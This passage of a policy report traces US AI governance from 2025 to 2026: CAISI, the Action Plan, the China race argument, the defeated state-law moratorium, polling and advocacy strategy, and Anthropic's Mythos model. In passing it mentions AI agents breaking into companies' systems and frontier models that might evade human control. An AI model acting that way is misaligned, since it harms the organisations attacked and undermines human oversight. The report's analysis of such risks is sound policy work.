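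Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie is closer to the truth on weapons and hacking, because the department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". But the department did not list loss of control, which was also much harder to demonstrate in mid-2025, so Carvao is closer to the truth on that risk.

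CAISI can ask a company for a model, test it, tell the company what it found and publish guidance, but it cannot demand the model, delay its release, order a repair or impose a fine. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, says that CAISI "is not empowered to publish regulations". The institute had none of these powers under its old name either. The government had lost more in January, when Trump cancelled the reporting duty and left it with only the information that companies chose to provide. Developers still have reason to cooperate, because federal scientists have classified knowledge about weapons that companies cannot get on their own. A company has the least reason to cooperate when it expects a bad result just before a launch.

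### The warning inside the Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the White House released the action plan that Trump had ordered, titled "Winning the Race". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the White House's announcement (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable".

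People who worried about frontier AI still found things to like in the plan. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) praised a section acknowledging that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan has CAISI work with frontier developers to evaluate such risks, including new kinds of cyberattack and help with building weapons of mass destruction. Researchers at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the plan's proposals for responding to AI incidents and securing military systems. The plan also includes research on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*).

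In 2016 the White House had put the danger decades away and advised officials not to let it affect policy much. An administration far more hostile to regulation now expected some of the risks soon, which is the second stage of acceptance. But the plan placed no new safety duty on developers, and AGORA classifies it as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector. Officials could no longer argue that there was plenty of time, and their reason for leaving companies alone was now the race with China.

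### The China argument

Cruz told the hearing that the country that leads in AI will shape the global order of the 21st century. Fox Business quoted him in *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Proponents of this view think that AI will become the basis of economic and military power, that America's lead is short, and that whoever holds the lead will set the terms for everyone else. They argue that Chinese developers will keep working while American ones wait for a regulator. The dangerous system would then be built anyway, a little later, under a government that Americans can neither vote out nor sue. They conclude that a domestic safety rule would give up America's lead without making anyone safer.

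The argument had support in both parties. Cantwell said she was "all for winning", and Schatz wanted American values to prevail, though he also asked colleagues to understand what they were racing for. The argument can persuade even people who take the risk of extinction seriously, since they may prefer that a fairly careful American company reach the most dangerous systems first.

Several premises of the argument for putting the race first are factual, and the American lead was indeed short. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, put China two to six months behind on language models and perhaps a couple of years behind on chips. Altman would say only that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time", and Brad Smith of Microsoft called the race close. These were rough impressions from politicians and executives who wanted government help, but people with very different interests gave similar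 ones.

It is much less certain that a few months' lead would be decisive. It might be if AI soon does most of the work of improving AI, because a small lead could then grow quickly. But in his testimony, Smith compared AI to electricity and argued that the countries that gain most from such a technology are often those that adopt it fastest and most widely, rather than those that invent it. He thought the race would be decided by whose products the rest of the world used, and that other countries would use American AI only if they could trust it. If he is right, some safety rules could help America win.

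How much safety rules slow developers depends on the rule. Altman said that OpenAI's new products reached Europe some months late, which is evidence that regulation can delay a launch, but not that it delays research. Cruz's evidence was broader and weaker. He noted that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that America's is now more than 50 percent larger, but he credited shale oil and gas as well as technology, and many other things also changed in thirty years. The most precise figures for delay at the hearing were about data centre permits, not AI safety. Smith said that Microsoft usually gets state and local permits in six to nine months, while a federal wetlands permit often takes 18 to 24. Publishing a safety plan takes a frontier developer very little time by comparison, but a licence that took six months to obtain could use up the whole lead.

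A US law can cover anyone who sells in the United States, so the claim that rules bind only Americans is partly wrong. China also has its own rules. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer many chatbots to the public, which is closer to prior approval than anything in American law. But this requirement is mainly meant to control political content, and it would not stop a Chinese laboratory from training a dangerous model for its own use or the army's. Those who make the claim are right that no American statute could stop that either.

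### Three replies

One reply is that Washington can protect the lead by slowing China instead of freeing American companies from rules. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips. This could work because, by Schmitt's estimates, America was much further ahead in chips than in models. A longer lead would leave time for testing. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, warned the committee that the controls have limits, because a country without the best chips can still "get a lot done".

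The administration itself was willing to loosen the export controls. It dropped a Biden rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries. The Department of Commerce later let companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, saying this would promote American dominance. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters of such sales want the world, including China, to depend on American hardware. That aim is coherent but hard to reconcile with the claim that delaying a few months for safety tests would be ruinous.

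Another reply is that the two countries could agree on limits and check each other's compliance, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear missiles. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use, because large training runs need tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town. Verifying what the chips were doing would be harder, and developers can do more with fewer chips as methods improve. As of spring 2026 no government had tried such inspections. Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that understanding included no way to verify compliance. So nobody had tested whether China would accept limits on AI or keep to them.

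The most fundamental reply is that an AI system nobody can control gives no advantage to the country that builds it. If Eliezer Yudkowsky was right in 2023 that a superhuman system built by present methods would kill everyone, it would do so whoever built it, and Beijing has as much reason to stop as Washington. This reply applies only to loss of control. A model that obeys its owner could still give its country a military edge, even if it also helps a terrorist make a virus. Proponents of racing can answer that the leading country has time to solve the control problem, which is true if it slows down to do so. Measuring who is ahead can't settle this disagreement, because nobody knows how likely loss of control is.

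### The moratorium on state AI laws

If safety rules handicap American companies, so do state rules, and by 2025 the states were writing them. In May the House passed Trump's "big, beautiful" budget bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. To satisfy the Senate's rules for budget bills, Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, the Senate text of June 5 tied the ten-year ban to $500 million in new broadband funds.

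The White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the moratorium, and it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). They could point to a real problem, since Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and almost 1,000 more proposed. But Congress had no national standard to replace them, so in practice the choice was between state rules and no rules.

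The opposition was unusually broad. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors as opponents. Governors wanted to protect their powers and broadband money. Child-safety groups feared losing state laws on sexual deepfakes and on chatbots that befriend children. Populists on the right, such as the broadcaster Steve Bannon, saw the clause as a favor to companies they already distrusted. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she had voted for the House bill without knowing it contained the clause.

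Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the senator who mattered most. Her state might have had to stop enforcing its laws on AI deepfakes and on AI in schools, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). She first negotiated a compromise with Cruz, a five-year pause with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*). Then she backed out and joined Cantwell, Ed Markey of Massachusetts and the Maine Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 early on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep the moratorium.

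### What the 99 votes meant

The count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz was one of the 99. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* (Brodkin, 2025) reports that he "accepted defeat" and voted against his own plan. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, other Republicans had nothing to gain by defending a lost and unpopular clause during an all-night session. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat was opposed, four Republican defectors were enough to defeat it. The vote shows that the moratorium could not get a majority, but not that nearly every senator wanted states to regulate AI.

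The reasons senators gave also show little sign of concern about catastrophic risk. Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Markey said that Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities" to enrich Big Tech billionaires. The Republican dissenters talked about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) adds that some valued their own states' AI laws and objected to putting popular internet grants at risk. Politicians do not always give their real reasons, but a senator who feared a catastrophe had no obvious motive to hide it.

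The worry played a minor part in the debate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in The New York Times that a ten-year ban was far too blunt when AI was changing so fast, and asked for a federal transparency rule instead. Greene objected that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Neither argument seems to have decided the outcome.

The vote still mattered for catastrophic risk. California had not yet passed SB 53, and New York's governor had not signed the RAISE Act. A moratorium would have discouraged both states from adopting these laws, or at least from enforcing them. Senators who wanted to protect children and country singers therefore also preserved state legislation, the only likely route to a frontier safety law. The coalition also showed that Republicans would defy the White House and the technology companies over AI when their voters recognised the harm.

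### The preemption order and the framework

Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption in the autumn, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. In December Trump acted without Congress, signing the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order begins by crediting him with revoking "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". According to AlgeriaTech's *Washington Draws a Line on State AI Regulation*, it set up a task force under the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the "onerous" ones. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money, as Cruz had.

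An executive order cannot override a state law, so the task force had to persuade judges that a particular law was unconstitutional or conflicted with existing federal law, and there was very little federal law on AI. Even without a court ruling, the threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant might lead a legislator in a small state to drop a bill. The order also required White House staff to draft a national law for Congress that would not override state laws on child safety. This exemption suggests the administration had learned from its defeat in July.

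The White House published the resulting framework on March 20, 2026. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* lists seven objectives, including preemption, the protection of children, free speech, copyright and American dominance, but none about catastrophic risk. According to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026), the White House is asking Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens", so the effect depends largely on what counts as undue. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the framework is nonbinding and warns against vague standards and open-ended liability. By those criteria, a general duty of reasonable care, like the one in SB 1047, would probably be an undue burden, but a duty to publish a safety plan might not be.

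The framework also advised Congress not to create a new rulemaking agency and to protect developers from lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The White House now opposed a regulator and wanted to limit the right to sue, the two remedies in Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 outline.

The framework needed 60 votes in the Senate to become law, and Bloomberg Government wrote that a lack of consensus could doom it. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center of the Debate* (2026) describes a discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had sunk the moratorium nine months earlier, as the clearest example of how to turn the framework into a statute.

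## Public opinion and the dispute over how to make the case to lawmakers

The White House framework of March 2026 left catastrophic risk out of its seven objectives, but most Americans say they worry about it. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 38 percent of adults are very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35 percent are somewhat concerned. "Somewhat concerned" is a mild answer to a question about survival, and giving it commits the respondent to nothing. Respondents worried more about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent).

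### What Americans say they want

Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The "more concerned" share rose from 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52 percent the next summer, the only large jump in the series (Pew Research Center, 2026). It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, most recently in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. Expectations of personal harm rose later. In March 2026, 55 percent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By September the figure was 53 percent.

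Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed in February 2026 said AI was advancing too quickly, while 2 percent said too slowly. Seven months later, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, put a similar question to 2,140 adults, and 64 percent chose "too fast" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Between the two polls, AI agents broke into real companies' systems and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. The comparison is rough because Pew let people answer "not sure", but it suggests that most of the public had made up its mind before the summer's news.

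Support for rules is higher still. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on rivalry with China, asked people to choose between safety rules and speed. A Fox News poll (Balara 2025, *Fox News Poll*) asked them to choose between caution and competing with China. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* covers the simpler question of whether government has done enough. The AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI Safety Majority*, campaigns for regulation.

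| Poll | Date and sample | What people had to choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2025, US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80 percent for rules, 9 percent for speed |
| Fox News (Balara) | December 2025, registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 for care, 2 in 10 for speed |
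| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 2026, US adults | Whether government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI | 65 percent "too little" |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Agree or disagree that a developer must demonstrate control over AI more capable than people before building it | 82 percent agree |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026, US adults | Support or oppose independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86 percent support, 9 percent oppose |

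The AI Policy Institute's number deserves the least weight because people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, especially if they haven't thought about the subject. Gallup and Fox avoided this problem by asking people to choose between two alternatives, and about 80 percent still chose caution. But even in those polls, choosing caution meant accepting only slower AI development, which nobody feels the way they would feel a higher bill or a lost job.

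Support for stopping AI development altogether depends heavily on the options pollsters offer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 pause letter, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 and found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. Quinnipiac gave people four choices a year later, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. A CBS News poll that month, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), similarly found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Much of the apparent majority for a pause therefore seems to consist of people who would prefer a slowdown but will accept a pause if a pollster offers nothing milder.

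The argument about the race with China has persuaded politicians more than voters. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, and Republicans cared more about China and economic growth.

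The public has little trust in the people who would regulate AI, which is less convenient for supporters of regulation. Pew found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. About six in ten weren't confident that companies would develop AI responsibly, and 74 percent told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Fox found little agreement on who should be in charge. Pollsters can ask about "independent safety standards" without saying who would write them, but lawmakers writing a bill have to name somebody, and some of the 86 percent will dislike the choice.

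### Why so large a majority moves few legislators

Legislators need to know how many people will change their vote over an issue, which political scientists call its salience. AI did badly on that measure in 2026. In the Associated Press's election-day survey of about 80,000 voters, about 4 in 10 named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, with the remaining voters split among all other issues (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in Gallup's polling, and *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that the economy also came first in Pew's. The most direct comparison comes from an AP-NORC survey that put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according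 to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Data centres mattered much more to voters, and were a major factor for over half of them according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), but people can oppose a building near their home without wanting safety tests for frontier models.

Suppose, for example, that a district has 300,000 voters, of whom 80 percent favour an AI safety law and 20 percent oppose it. If one supporter in a hundred would change their vote over the issue, a legislator who blocks the law loses 2,400 votes. If one opponent in ten would change theirs, perhaps because they work in the industry or distrust all federal regulation, a legislator who backs it loses 6,000. Even before counting donations, a legislator seeking re-election would do better to side with the minority.

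Gun control is the usual example of a popular measure failing in Congress. In April 2013, a few months after the Sandy Hook school shooting, polls found around 90 percent support for background checks on more gun buyers. The Senate voted 54–46 for a bipartisan amendment to require them, six votes short of the 60 it needed. Many gun owners chose candidates based on the issue, while many supporters of the checks did not.

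Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) looked for the same pattern in 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002. After they controlled for the preferences of affluent Americans and organised interest groups, the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy. Critics replied that average and affluent Americans agree on most questions, so their influence is hard to separate and ordinary people often get what they want. Affluent Americans probably hold much the same views on AI safety standards as everyone else, so the finding about interest groups is more relevant to AI.

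A majority that doesn't feel strongly about an issue can still have some influence on lawmakers. R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators also worry about opinions voters don't yet hold strongly, because a future opponent could stir them up. A senator who blocks a safety bill takes a small political risk, which becomes very large if an AI system kills people before the next election. Incidents matter so much in Kingdon's theory partly because they can make an opinion that most people already hold important enough to decide votes.

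Neither party has established itself as the one voters trust on AI. About 4 in 10 of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party on the issue, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll in September. However, 67 percent of adults told AP-NORC that they disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Party leaders have little to gain from an issue on which voters give them no credit. But voters in both parties can still support the same AI bill without feeling that they have changed sides, which is no longer true of climate change.

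### What is known about legislators' own views

No representative survey of members of Congress about catastrophic AI risk seems to exist. Members seldom answer academic surveys, and their staff have reasons to be careful. The closest evidence comes from surveys of local US policymakers that Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues conducted in 2022 and 2023. A majority supported government oversight of AI, and Republicans moved from minority to majority support between the two surveys. Many respondents felt they did not know enough about AI to make decisions about it. But county and city officials face less lobbying from AI developers than senators do, and the surveys asked mainly about nearer-term harms such as surveillance and misinformation.

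In an experiment, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 state legislators on behalf of a think tank. Some emails told a story about AI and others gave expert information, and the researchers recorded who opened the links. Legislators opened links in the two kinds of email about as often, even though the subject was technical. Opening a link doesn't show that a legislator would vote for a bill, and the emails were sent before ChatGPT was released. The study remains unusual in this field because it randomly assigned the messages to legislators.

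The evidence about opinion in Congress is mostly anecdotal. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small Washington lobbying group called the Center for AI Policy, wrote in 2025 that the Republican staff he met were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting to learn the Trump administration's position. If he was right, a change in the White House's position would win more votes for regulation than any campaign aimed at Congress.

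### Soares's case for plain speech

Advocates who see the same danger disagree about what to tell these legislators. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks most advocates have been too timid. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner where he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence might start to wipe people out in as little as three years.

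Soares argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker. An advocate who seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone invites others to treat the belief as shameful. One who talks only about terrorists but worries most about superintelligence also risks sounding evasive, and draws attention to the wrong problem. Soares defines courage as stating the real concern plainly, and he thinks an advocate can do this while politely telling a senator that they needn't agree. He also rejects the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction justifies action, because he doesn't think the chance is tiny and because people have learned to ignore that kind of appeal.

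Soares's main evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is better than most people would have predicted for a book with that title, and a friend of Soares who had helped draft SB 1047 said the response was slightly breaking their model of the Overton window. But seven is a tiny sample, and Soares says that most elected officials declined to comment. The members of Congress who praised the book in private would not endorse it publicly. Under this report's standard, an official has to name the risk in public to reach even the first stage, so private praise doesn't count.

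Soares also blames timidity for the trouble SB 1047 ran into. He says the bill more or less required annual safety reports, and that people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for so little. In his view, politicians therefore reasonably suspected an attempt at regulatory capture, and Vance and Cruz did talk about regulation that way. His description is unfair to the bill, which went well beyond reports and whose opponents attacked it for demanding too much. The friend who had helped write it drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares concedes that the events fit both views and don't show which is right.

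Readers who replied to his essay accepted much of it but distinguished speaking confidently from pretending that a claim is obvious. A listener who finds the claim far from obvious may conclude that the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are stupid, and may not voice their real objection. One reply suggested stating the concern plainly while marking which parts are easier to accept, since "AI is a huge deal" needs much less argument than "the AI might want to take our stuff". Another pointed out that an advocate can speak with conviction about a serious risk of extinction without sharing the certainty in the book's title.

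### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, has tried something close to Soares's method on a larger scale. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), its policy adviser Leticia García describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians of several parties between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were from the House of Commons, about as many were from the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The group spoke openly about extinction. García found that few of the parliamentarians knew much about AI risk, but most were willing to discuss it seriously. More than a hundred parliamentarians have since put their names to ControlAI's public campaign.

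This is good evidence that a legislator can hear a stranger use the word "extinction" and keep listening, and that some will then repeat it in public. It doesn't show that plain speech works better than a softer message, because ControlAI had no comparison group of politicians who heard only about transparency or had no briefing at all. Those who accepted the invitation were probably more interested to begin with, and ControlAI reported on its own success. AI also improved quickly and received more newspaper coverage during this period, so some of the hundred might have come to agree anyway.

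Signing a statement also carries little risk, especially for a British backbencher or peer who controls no committee and faces no expensive primary. An American senator who signed would risk an industry-funded opponent. The British government's plans for an AI bill have stalled despite the signatures. ControlAI could learn much more by choosing at random which offices to visit first, or which of two messages to use, as the Schiffs did with their emails.

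### The case for asking for less

Other advocates think what a group asks for matters more than its tone. They argue that when a group that has called for a pause later supports something modest, opponents can quote the earlier call and say the group wants to give away America's main technological advantage, or bring up Yudkowsky's 2023 remark about bombing data centres. They think a group that asks only for published safety plans and incident reports is harder to caricature. The laws passed so far fit this advice, since Newsom vetoed a bill that would have imposed a duty of care and signed a disclosure law a year later.

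But modest requests can also fail or be used against those who make them. In 2016 MIRI recommended against broad regulation, and the White House agreed and did very little. If every safety group asks for transparency, legislators may treat it as all that safety requires. OpenAI's proposal to write the state disclosure laws into federal law and then preempt the states would prevent states from requiring more. Some advocates therefore want at least a few organisations to keep raising stronger options, even if others do the negotiating.

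Social scientists have studied whether such organisations help or harm the moderate ones. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about the animal rights movement and one about climate change. Everyone read about a moderate group, and some also read about a more radical group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group never changed, but people supported that group more if the radical group used extreme tactics such as destroying property. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, and readers identified with them more easily.

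The effect came from radical tactics, not from radical goals alone, which makes the study hard to apply to the AI debate. MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI have radical goals, but they pursue them with books, letters, briefings and lawful marches. The experiments give no reason to think either that demanding a worldwide halt makes a transparency bill look more moderate or that it does harm. This agrees with Slow Boring's complaint that nobody has shown that making outrageous demands works.

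There are other reasons for caution. People in these experiments read short descriptions and answered at once, while a senator deals with the same groups for years and hears from their opponents. The researchers measured support for a group, not for a bill. In earlier work, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests reduce support for the movement behind them, so a moderate faction might gain while the cause as a whole loses. Outside the laboratory, Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after climate activists blocked a motorway around London. Those who became more aware of the radical group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate one. Since the whole country heard about the blockade, the study had no unexposed comparison group.

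### Starting with jobs and children

A third school would leave extinction out of the opening argument. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Philip Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025) makes this case, arguing that people struggle to act on extinction because they avoid thinking about their own deaths, misjudge the speed of exponential growth, and can't picture themselves in the story. The team tested messages on 1,063 people. Those about jobs and children had the most power to mobilise, and those about existential risk came last in every demographic group.

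A larger experiment in Britain had similar results. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, reported a preregistered trial in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and were then offered ways to act, including signing a real petition. On the Lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored highest at 100, followed by job losses at 58 and human extinction at 14. These scores compare the messages with one another and are not percentages of readers who responded. Over a quarter of participants signed the petition.

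Both experiments tested what makes ordinary people act after a few minutes' reading. ControlAI was trying to persuade politicians in private meetings, where it had time to answer objections and needed only one person to agree. Extinction could easily work well as the subject of a briefing even if it is the worst subject for a petition. Nobody has run the trial in the United States on a representative sample. Environmental harm may have scored well in Britain partly because climate campaigns there had already taught people how to act on it.

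Trippenbach works with the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, so the paper and the foundation's surveys are not independent support for each other. Campaigners often cite figures attributed to the foundation, that concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, as proof that warnings about extinction have backfired. The figures show a real fall only if both came from the same question put to similar samples, and those who cite them don't show this. Surveys with different answer options can differ by 30 points, as the polls on a pause do.

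Public discussion of AI catastrophe faded for a while. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) remarked in March that people had started using AI to plan children's birthday parties and had stopped talking about the end of the world. But Pew's measure of Americans' general concern hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, and the September polls found large majorities worried about survival and in favour of human control. Even a large fall in concern would not show that the warnings caused it, and the headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about catastrophe makes people more worried about it.

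The practical argument for emphasising concrete harms is that laws passed in response to them can also bring in broader rules. Its supporters' favourite precedent is Britain's Online Safety Act. Public anger over Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died after seeing self-harm content online, helped produce a law with a regulator, and ministers have since extended it to AI chatbots. In the United States, worries about children and deepfakes helped defeat the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, so California could still pass SB 53.

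Trump's order of December 2025, which followed the moratorium, shows the weakness of this plan. It proposed to override state AI laws but exempted child safety. Once opponents of regulation know which harm has brought voters into a coalition, they can concede that point and keep opposing other rules. A parent who wanted protection from chatbots may then be satisfied, although nobody has to test a frontier model for its ability to evade control. Campaigners who begin with children or jobs would need to persuade their new supporters of the larger problem before opponents make such a concession, and no experiment has yet measured how many supporters come to accept it.

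### Research or lobbying

Green-Lowe thought the choice of message mattered less than the number of people delivering it. In a series of essays in 2025, he estimated that work on US AI governance employed about three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He saw the central problem as one of incentives, because an AI company's executives receive most of the profit from an early release and bear only a small part of the damage if it goes wrong. He argued that researchers already understood this well enough, and that changing it required people to meet legislators, draft bills and count votes.

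He had an interest in the conclusion because his group was short of money and asking for donations, but his argument does not depend on that. He wrote that waiting would make sense if advocates didn't know which policies would help, didn't know how to lobby, or lacked senior people, but he thought none of these was a good excuse by 2025. Audits, liability insurance and protection for whistleblowers would each force a chief executive to get a second opinion before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars to build. He thought anyone who still considers it too early for any regulation should name a drawback large enough to outweigh that benefit.

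Most replies came from people who shared Green-Lowe's aims. One objection was that lobbying can make things worse. Safety advocates had worked closely with the Biden administration, which acted on some of their ideas, and Republicans then opposed those ideas because Biden had adopted them. Green-Lowe largely agreed about Biden's executive order. He thought it had reduced the danger only slightly and that groups should insist on sponsors from both parties. Others thought the order was still worthwhile because it made testing normal and because companies that must report bad results have a reason to avoid them.

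Another reply was that safety groups can't outspend an industry that raises hundreds of billions of dollars, and that companies would adopt a good technical solution without any law because a safe product sells better. Green-Lowe was comparing only policy research with lobbying and did not object to technical research. Technical research and lobbying also require different skills, so an engineer can't become a lobbyist just because a donor moves a grant.

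Green-Lowe's ratio is one participant's estimate and depends on who counts as an advocate. It is also weak evidence of what additional funding would achieve. Research has sometimes supplied what lobbying lacked. Wiener, for example, drew the contents of SB 53 from the expert report that Newsom commissioned. Federal policy offers more support for Green-Lowe's argument. By the end of 2024 senators had a licensing framework, a bill based on it and several years of studies, but no committee chair or party leader willing to spend time on them. Lobbyists might have found one, but most of the money that could have paid for lobbyists came from a few donors who had reasons to avoid a partisan fight.

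## April to August 2026, when new capabilities and security incidents reached Washington

Eighteen days after the White House published a framework that left out catastrophic risk, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to ITPro, the company said it had found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" in a few weeks, which are flaws the software's makers did not know about and so had not fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

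Anthropic gave the model to selected partners, including Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix their products before attackers had anything similar. Defense One (2026) reported that intelligence officials were already discussing how such tools might help both friendly and hostile forces.

The first evidence came from a company with a product to sell, but officials could check it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that by May the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for security flaws in Microsoft's products.

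### Who in government heard about it

Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior officials before the launch, including staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). On April 7, the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about the model's risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the bankers were in Washington anyway. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on Fox News and called it appropriate, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

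Ten days later Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Dario Amodei. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" and said it had covered the balance between innovation and safety. When reporters asked President Trump about it, he said, "I have no idea" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026)).

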